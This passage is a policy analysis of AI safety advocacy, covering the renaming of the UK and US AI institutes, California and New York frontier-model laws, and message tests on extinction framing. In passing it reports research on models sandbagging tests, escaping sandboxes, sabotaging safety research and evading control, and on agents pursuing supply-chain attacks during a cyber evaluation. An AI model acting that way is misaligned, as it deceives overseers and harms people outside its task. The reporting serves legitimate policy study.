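The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, also objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence, and argued that such systems were themselves a security threat because hackers could exploit them. This fear that the government would create new dangers differs from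 the usual complaint about security language, which is that officials will stop discussing some dangers.

### Did the British work change?

Kyle's promise can be checked against the institute's publications. In August 2024, six months before the renaming, the institute announced a series of projects on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting) and said they would focus on "risks from loss of control and autonomy". Ministers had left out the phrase "loss of control", but on 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the Munich speech, the institute published its approach to "misuse and loss of control" on its website.

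The institute's later research also follows the 2023 plan closely. The founding paper proposed testing whether models could copy themselves, and in spring 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for that ability. The paper also proposed testing for deception, and in December 2025 the institute reported on ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In March 2026 it published a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run them, and in April it published an update on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

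After the renaming, some staff spoke more bluntly about catastrophic risk than ministers had before it. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's alignment team explained its research agenda on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The team said that it worked on systems that could cause "egregious harm" while outside human control, and that no known technical remedy was reliable beyond AGI. The audience, however, consisted largely of people who already took the subject seriously.

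For a wider audience, the AI Security Institute describes the loss-of-control problem in language that would suit a defence white paper. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on misaligned AI. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, applicants should help to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security" even if the systems attempt to, or design systems that don't attempt to in the first place. Researchers call these two standard halves of the problem control and alignment. By February 2026 the project had £27 million from the government and its partners, and had chosen its first 60 projects.

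The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has a separate chapter on loss of control risks and tracks how well models can copy themselves and carry out AI research in simplified tests. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper chamber, relayed its finding that some of the capabilities a model would need "to evade human control are improving". The Library added that nobody knew how fast such capabilities would advance or whether AI systems would use them.

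Staff numbers also went up. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had hired 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and listed alignment and control among the solutions they worked on, though the total doesn't show how many of them worked on either.

Funding is weaker evidence than publications. The latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that combines testing of advanced AI with cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, without showing how much the institute will receive. The publication list isn't a neutral sample either, because the institute decides what goes on it. But it does show that the institute's research on loss of control continued after the name changed.

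The institute has also kept its access to models. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and another with Microsoft in May 2026, and has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. The companies cooperate voluntarily. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. They think its access to the most advanced models is under threat. The lack of legal power dates from the founding paper and is unrelated to the institute's name.

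### The American replacement

The American institute started with a broad idea of safety and later narrowed it to a list of risks. NIST created the institute at President Biden's direction, and its 2024 strategic vision for the institute rested on two principles, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that AI safety depends on science. Neither principle mentions a specific danger, though "safety" could easily include loss of control.

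President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He nevertheless made security the main reason for the centre to test models. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

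The statement did not mention loss of control. The closest it came was a reference to "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. It thus instructed American officials to look for hidden misbehaviour in Chinese models as a matter of national security, but included no similar instruction for American ones.

The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the new name. Testers can already demonstrate that a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack, but the case for loss of control was still largely a forecast in 2025, as Gladstone's had been a year earlier. An official could cite the word to leave loss of control out, and anyone who wanted to include it would have to wait for an incident.

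Opinions differed on how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competition.

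The published tests give some support to both MacKenzie's side and Carvao's. British and American officials jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. MacKenzie's side can point out that the two governments still test models together, and Carvao's that the 2026 findings are about who is ahead. Three evaluations are too few to settle the disagreement, and officials may have tested other models without publishing the results.

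American officials returned to the subject in October 2026, when NIST, which CAISI belongs to, joined two security agencies in issuing the voluntary practices on "control incidents". Such incidents had happened by then, so they were presumably demonstrable. The guidance shows that a federal agency under Trump could address AI systems that escape their operators' limits, but Lutnick's narrower mandate may still have done harm in the 16 months before that.

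### A report for many governments

Governments have also covered all these dangers in one document. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it and assigned the institute to run its secretariat.

The latest edition, from 2026, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It lists loss of human control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. So a government worried about biological weapons and one worried about jobs receive the same text, and both will find loss of control covered there.

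Under the original plan, academics would write the report, countries would send representatives to an advisory panel, and the report would not recommend policies. A government can accept a summary of the evidence on those terms without believing its most serious warnings or agreeing to do anything. The report's account of expert disagreement about loss of control also made it easier to accept.

But the report gave officials a source to cite. When Kyle told Parliament that models themselves might be dangerous, a week and a half after leaving this out of a press release, he attributed the warning to Bengio's report. He could say that an international panel of scientists had raised the possibility that AI might escape control, even though he would not say so on his own authority. Advocates who want to state the catastrophic rationale openly may find a report like this more useful than another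 open letter.

### Did the security label protect the work or narrow it?

On the favourable reading, the new label disguised the institutes' work, or at least made it more appealing to new governments that wanted to talk about growth and defence. The institutes described themselves in those terms and kept testing for the same dangers. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said at the renaming that its focus had been on security "from the start". The British research supports the claim of continuity, since work on control went on and the staff grew.

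It is unclear whether the label caused that. Kyle told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and he didn't suggest that the institute would otherwise have closed. An Australian institute still had "safety" in its name when the British one extended their partnership in May 2026, so the word can be defended in at least some places. The British institute might have done just as well with its old name, or Labour might have underfunded it because the name made it sound as though it was there to slow AI down.

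On an unfavourable reading, the security label limited what institutes could say, and so what governments heard. This fits the American mandate better than the British one, and it fits the Munich press release but not the institute's own publications. Both governments used security as their justification, but British staff kept loss of control on their list of priorities while Lutnick's statement left it out, so the label alone can't explain the difference. Advocates who accept security language have less reason to worry about an institute's name than about whether its written mandate still includes the danger they fear.

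Security work can also unintentionally produce evidence for the catastrophic rationale. In 2026 the British institute was running a routine cyber evaluation to measure how useful AI would be to a hacker when AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its staff later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. In September they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

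The government's language changed that autumn. On 12 October ministers announced a programme of cyber defences. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named "AI loss of control risk", a phrase Kyle had avoided, as something a planned cyber security law might cover. It still presented the risk as a security issue, as part of protecting hospitals and utilities.

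At the end of November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the new prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They warned that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were alarmed partly because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. In 2023, the institute's founding paper had suggested tracking this.

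Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and repeated the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can step in when it goes wrong. The last includes keeping AI away from "bad actors", which almost reverses the order of February 2025. Burnham still gave security reasons. He talked about a recent attack on the government's pensions and benefits department, which he believed AI had assisted, and said he didn't wish to be alarmist.

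Here a head of government openly gave catastrophic and security reasons together, on the advice of an institute with "security" in its name. Recent events probably mattered more than the name. Burnham had taken office only in July, AI agents had caused a run of incidents since then, and he told the committee that the growth in the issue's salience had been "unbelievable". The institute could advise him because it had worked on control for years. His office said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, though the government still can't compel a company to let it test a model.

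## What have laws argued for on each basis achieved?

Only legislators can give officials the power to demand a model for testing or to block its release. American states have done more about the most advanced models than Congress or Parliament. California offers the best comparison because its legislators have voted on bills argued for on each basis. State Senator Scott Wiener twice asked them to regulate the largest AI models to prevent catastrophes. In 2025 they also passed a law on chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. New York later passed a law similar to Wiener's second bill.

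| Bill | Reason given in public | Reason in the text | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, crimes by poorly supervised models | Take reasonable care, be able to shut models down, hire auditors, hold back unsafe models | The governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Openness about catastrophic risk | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
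| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Safety and openness for the largest models | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with faster reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 243, California, 2025 | Protecting children and vulnerable users | Suicide, self-harm, sexual content | Tell users they are talking to AI, respond to suicidal users, protect minors | In force since January 2026 |

### What SB 1047 would have required

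Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, which was about ten times the computing power behind any model of the time. The bill's aim was to prevent "critical harm", which the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines as any of four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
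- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The third item covers much of what people mean by loss of control, although the drafters didn't use the phrase.

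Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model of this size.

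Developers would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. These included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The duty would have applied even if nobody had been hurt, which is the main difference from the reporting duty that California later enacted. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a newly trained model, those limits would have started at about $10 million and $30 million.

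Legislators softened the bill over the summer. In June it required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, but by August it required only "reasonable care". Legislators dropped plans for a new state division that would have accredited auditors and received reports, and gave part of its work to the attorney general. To protect small companies, they exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. But they also made the audits start earlier, in 2026 instead of 2028.

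The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1.

### Who heard about extinction

Newspaper readers mostly heard the security rationale for SB 1047. Fortune (2024) described it as a bill against people who might use AI for "nefarious purposes", such as cyberattacks or perfecting biological weapons. In a milder statement to legislators, Wiener promised "guardrails" that would let Californians enjoy the benefits of AI without compromising safety or security. The drafters warned in the bill's findings that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might help to create weapons of mass destruction, but they didn't mention extinction.

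Legislators received a much franker document. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who feared "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee's staff repeated the phrase when they called the bill a strong framework for dealing with that danger. They also quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement in full and listed its best-known signatories. The center's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of the bill's three sponsors.

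The catastrophic rationale was therefore missing from the statute and much of the press coverage, but it was on the first page of the committee's briefing. The advocates chose which reason to present to the public, and they can't fairly be accused of concealing the other.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring how people would use a model and for applying stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

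The first objection is a reason to cover more models, and the second is a reason to require less of the models already covered. A governor who held both could have asked for either a stricter bill or a more lenient one.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that states should leave national security to Washington. But he wanted rules based on evidence, and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety". Eight months later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also used the word "demonstrable" when he left loss of control out of the American institute's mandate. Newsom also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days, as people who favour leading with accepted concerns would predict.

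A governor may have reasons for a veto that the public message leaves out, though. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry's trade groups opposed SB 1047, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their lobbying may have mattered more than the reasons given in the message.

### What Soares and the drafter each concluded

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the institute's president, Nate Soares, recalls advising the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and to propose rules strong enough to avert it. He believes the milder bill sent the wrong message. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance that it would "entrench the tech incumbents". To Soares, these remarks showed that politicians suspected regulatory capture, in which big companies use rules to keep out competitors. He thinks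 their suspicion made sense, because a request for annual reports looked "fishy" coming from people who said they believed everyone might die.

Soares reports that a friend of his who helped draft SB 1047 came to the opposite conclusion. The friend thought the bill was "just slightly too controversial" and that watering it down a little more might have saved it.

Soares concedes that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views", because he and the drafter each found a way to read it as support for what they already believed. The drafter has since become somewhat more open to Soares's approach, after seeing who was willing to endorse Soares's book on superintelligence, but still isn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. Frankness that worked in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier.

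Some of the record counts against Soares's reading. He describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, but it would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, a natural thing to ask for if you fear a catastrophe. Several of the biggest AI companies fought the bill, which would be odd if it favored them. Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote in the California legislature, which passed the bill by at least three to one, and nothing in Newsom's letter suggests that he suspected a ploy.

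Newsom's main complaint also weakens the drafter's theory. He objected to which models the bill covered, and a milder bill with the same threshold would have had the same problem.

Soares has since recalled expecting that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public debate, though he admits that this could be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and the drafter had different aims for the bill, even though they roughly agreed about the votes. It is hard to think of an opponent in 2024 whom a stricter bill with more talk of extinction would have won over.

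### SB 53 was franker and weaker

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate advanced models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener designed SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

This time the drafters included loss of control in the findings and something very close to it in the definition of "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of the law lists three ways in which a model might contribute to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that make a risk catastrophic. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could do harm while "evading the control of its frontier developer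 or user", which requires neither an attacker nor a crime. Legislators still didn't mention extinction, and 50 casualties is a very low threshold for anyone worried about the whole human species, but an official who reads the law will see that loss of control is a different problem from foreign spying.

SB 53 imposes much weaker duties. It is "much narrower than its predecessor" and takes "a very light-touch approach", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, but the state sets no standard for the framework's contents. Developers don't have to be able to shut a model down, and the state can't stop them from releasing one that is unreasonably dangerous.

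During 2025, legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those in which someone has actually been harmed.

A few of the remaining duties concern loss of control. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Their frameworks must cover the possibility that such a model gets around human oversight. This matters because a company might lose control of a system long before selling it. The law also bars companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report it.

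Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and the AI company Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, but the Senate passed an early version 37–0.

The bill with the franker text passed, but it also required less. The drafter can say that watering it down worked, and Soares can say that the result does little about the danger. The franker text probably didn't cause the bill to pass, because the weaker duties, the experts' report and Anthropic's support all came at the same time. But naming loss of control didn't stop the bill from passing, even with a governor who had been wary of burdening the industry.

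### The threshold problem

Newsom was right to worry about thresholds, but SB 53, which he later signed, has the same flaw because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some of the most capable models in the world. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that Kaplan's comparison includes the later stages of training, which also count under SB 53.

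Anthropic has probably trained at least one model above the threshold, so it would still have to publish a framework. But SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. A company could therefore lose control of one of the year's best models, with fatal results, and have no duty under the law to report it.

In June 2024, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that it was "not unthinkable" that a model trained with a tenth of SB 1047's threshold for computing power would one day be dangerous. The bill therefore required a state agency to update the threshold by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

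### New York copies California, and Washington objects

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Legislators wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill's "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

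According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's law, SB 53, or else veto it. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version that took much of its wording from SB 53 but kept some of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) thought that she had tempered the bill under pressure from technology companies, and that it went no further in substance than California's law.

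New York's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model "evading the control of the developer or user", as Davis Polk notes, because so much of the text came from California. Like Newsom, Hochul seems to have been comfortable with catastrophic risk as a reason to regulate but uncomfortable with how much the regulation would burden developers.

New York's version is stronger in two ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so officials could make the law stricter without another vote. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

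By October 2026 Illinois had joined them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. No state has yet enacted a law with the powers in SB 1047.

The federal government could still override these laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directs federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so Congress is the greater threat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override. A safety group complained that their draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

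The draft that Senate negotiators offered in September would also override state AI laws. In exchange, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, AI companies would owe a duty of care and the government could block unsafe models. These provisions are close to the core of what Newsom vetoed. Someone who fears a catastrophe might reasonably give up SB 53 and the RAISE Act for them, if they stayed in the bill until the final vote and officials were willing to use the new powers. By early December, Congress had not enacted either draft. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

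### Laws to protect children from chatbots

Newsom signed SB 243, the first American state law on companion chatbots, two weeks after SB 53. Its supporters cited teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and its duties closely match that concern. Companies must make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Users injured by a violation can sue.

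These duties would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. They apply to what a chatbot tells a vulnerable person, so a company could obey all of them while training a system that nobody could control. Companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on crisis referrals and on how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, but not on whether they can control their models.

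A stricter bill argued for on child safety grounds also failed. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban on the products for minors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, chaired the Assembly committee that had examined both of Wiener's bills.

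Newsom thus faced a strict and a mild bill on each subject, and he vetoed both strict bills and signed both mild ones. One of the signed bills included loss of control in its text, and the other had no catastrophic rationale. Four decisions by one governor are a tiny sample, but in these cases the burden on companies, not the reason for the bill, predicted the result.

In October 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors and requiring companies to check users' ages. This would do no more about loss of control than SB 243. But a month earlier they had introduced their bill on testing advanced AI, which defines loss of control very broadly. For these two senators, at least, interest in one subject didn't push out the other. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 was still asking for action on both.

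### Local resistance to data centres

Opponents of data centres have had a more tangible effect on the industry than any of these laws. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against new sites. Local opposition held up more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Residents of one small Pennsylvania town defeated a project with a petition of just over 1,800 signatures. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near them.

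Most of these people oppose data centres because of noise, strain on water supplies and higher electricity bills, not because they worry about superintelligence. But AI companies need data centres to train and run their models, so a campaign over water could in principle slow the development of dangerous systems, unlike a law on chatbot disclosures.

The effect is probably small. A company that loses one site can try another county or country, and a dollar figure for delayed projects includes some that would have failed anyway or will go ahead a few months late. Companies can also meet many of the objections by paying for their own power or using less water, without losing any computing capacity. No permit dispute ends with a company having a duty to test a model or keep it under control. Kaplan's disclosure is another reason for doubt, because it means companies can build leading models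 with less computing power than many people had assumed. A shortage of sites might even encourage them to look harder for efficient methods.

If resistance became strong enough to limit construction nationwide, the protesters would have achieved something like the cap on computing power that Gladstone proposed, but for completely different reasons. They would have no reason to keep the cap once their water and electricity were safe.

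### Do narrow laws grow into broad ones?

Supporters of leading with accepted concerns answer the complaint that these laws miss the point by arguing that a narrow law can be a beginning. They say it creates a regulator and a group of voters who will defend it, and that legislators can add to it later. Their favourite example is Britain's Online Safety Act.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for years, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. The Act now requires platforms to deal with illegal material and protect children, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them.

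The Act has grown since then. Ministers have added new priority offences, and Ofcom has extended its codes of practice without new legislation. After people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people on the social network X, the government extended the Act to AI chatbots, which it had not fully covered. In March 2026 ministers gained the power to restrict children's access to whole categories of service. Child safety evidently gave the Act lasting support, since it grew even though more than half a million people signed a petition for repeal, which Parliament debated and rejected.

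The Act is a weaker precedent for catastrophic risk than it first appears. The government's 2019 plans already covered terrorism as well as harm to children, so one girl's death helped build support for a law that was broad from its first draft. Every later addition has also concerned what people see, share or make online. An AI chatbot that produces illegal images fits easily into that scheme, but a model that deceives its developers during training has no users and publishes nothing, so Ofcom would have no obvious reason to look at it.

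Three years after the Act passed, ministers first proposed that a law might deal with loss of control, and they chose a planned cyber security law. In Britain, the security rationale has so far brought loss of control closer to legislation than the child safety rationale has.

Ministers and Ofcom could extend the Act because Parliament had given them the power to do so, which suggests that a law needs such a power to grow. California's legislators wrote a similar power into SB 1047 but left it out of SB 53, while New York's new office has a version of it. An advocate who has to settle for a weak law on advanced AI may get more from a clause that lets officials strengthen it than from another reporting duty.

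## Do warnings of extinction move the public less than nearer concerns?

People who lead with jobs or child safety usually make the practical argument that more voters will sign petitions and write to their representatives about those concerns than about extinction. Two message tests, one American and one British, support this argument. In both, extinction did worse than any other reason the researchers tried. But other researchers compared people who had just read about extinction with people who hadn't, and found that the warnings did change readers' beliefs.

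These results don't conflict. A message can do worse than others in a comparison and still be persuasive, and it can persuade people without leading them to act.

### An American contest between 18 messages

The American test came from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to get the public to act on AI, and two partner organisations. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

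Jobs came first, children also did very well, and weapons had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. The abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result, because it came last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

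Messages about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so adding a security reason to a catastrophic one may move some people whom warnings of extinction do not. But Trippenbach and colleagues put the two dangers in separate messages, so the survey did not test them together.

Three messages are also a small sample of what an advocate might say on a theme. One poorly rated line, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better-written warning about extinction might likewise have improved the extinction theme's score.

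People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

### What a ranking can't show

Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 of these questions and so saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Each message received about 3,500 views across the sample, so chance is unlikely to explain why extinction ranked last.

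People who rate messages one by one often give nearly all of them high marks. MaxDiff avoids this by making them choose among the messages, but it produces only a ranking. To illustrate, suppose Ann and Ben each see four messages, and we know how likely each of them would be to sign a petition after reading any one of them alone.

| Message read | Ann's chance of signing | Ben's chance of signing |
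|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% |
| Jobs | 70% | 10% |
| Children | 65% | 9% |
| Weapons | 60% | 8% |
| Extinction | 55% | 7% |

Ann and Ben both pick the jobs message as the most compelling and the extinction message as the least. A simple score for a message is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. For both Ann and Ben, jobs scores +1, extinction −1 and the other two messages 0. But the extinction message nearly doubled Ann's chance of signing, while no message made Ben more likely to sign.

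To tell Ann from Ben, researchers would have to give different messages to different people and compare them with a group that read nothing. Seismic's respondents each saw the whole range of messages, so the survey couldn't measure the effect of any single message.

MaxDiff also relies on people knowing what would move them, and a 2026 climate study by Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters gives a reason to doubt that they do. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them to act on climate change. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and pictures of floods close to home worked better. This suggests that a frightening message can do better in the field than people predict. But all the messages were about climate change itself, so the study didn't test whether campaigners would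 do better to talk instead about a side benefit such as cleaner air.

### The British trial

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial on 3,467 adults. A technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with nearer concerns reports the results in a LessWrong post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

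These scores are less precise than they look, because the post doesn't explain how the lab calculated the index. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, the lab planned to measure both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, so the index may combine the two. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the others to match. A score of 14 would then mean an effect about a seventh as large as the strongest one, but it wouldn't show how large either effect was. The scores would be 100 and 14 if reading about the environment raised signatures by 35 percentage points and reading about extinction raised them by 5, but also if the increases were 7 points and 1 point.

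By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to sign one. But that figure covers everyone in the study, including those who had read about extinction, so it doesn't show which harm prompted the most signatures.

According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though this could be because people already inclined to act get angry more easily. People were also readier to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. These findings would help explain why the environment did so well, and they fit the strong local resistance to data centres.

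The American and British results are consistent on extinction but differ on which concern should replace it. Jobs came first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain. But Seismic had no environmental theme, and the British trial had no separate category for children. An advocate choosing an opening line from these two studies would have to guess how the top concern in each study would have done in the other.

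Both organisations want to help campaigners, but only Seismic had a clear stake in this result. Trippenbach and colleagues argue throughout their paper for starting with everyday harms. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a communications specialist who found the paper useful, describes it as "arguing for one mobilisation strategy". Social Change Lab seems to have started from a different position. Before the trial, the lab complained in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests about AI dealt with specific harms "rather than the larger systemic risks AI poses". It then found that the specific harms worked better, which makes the finding a little more credible.

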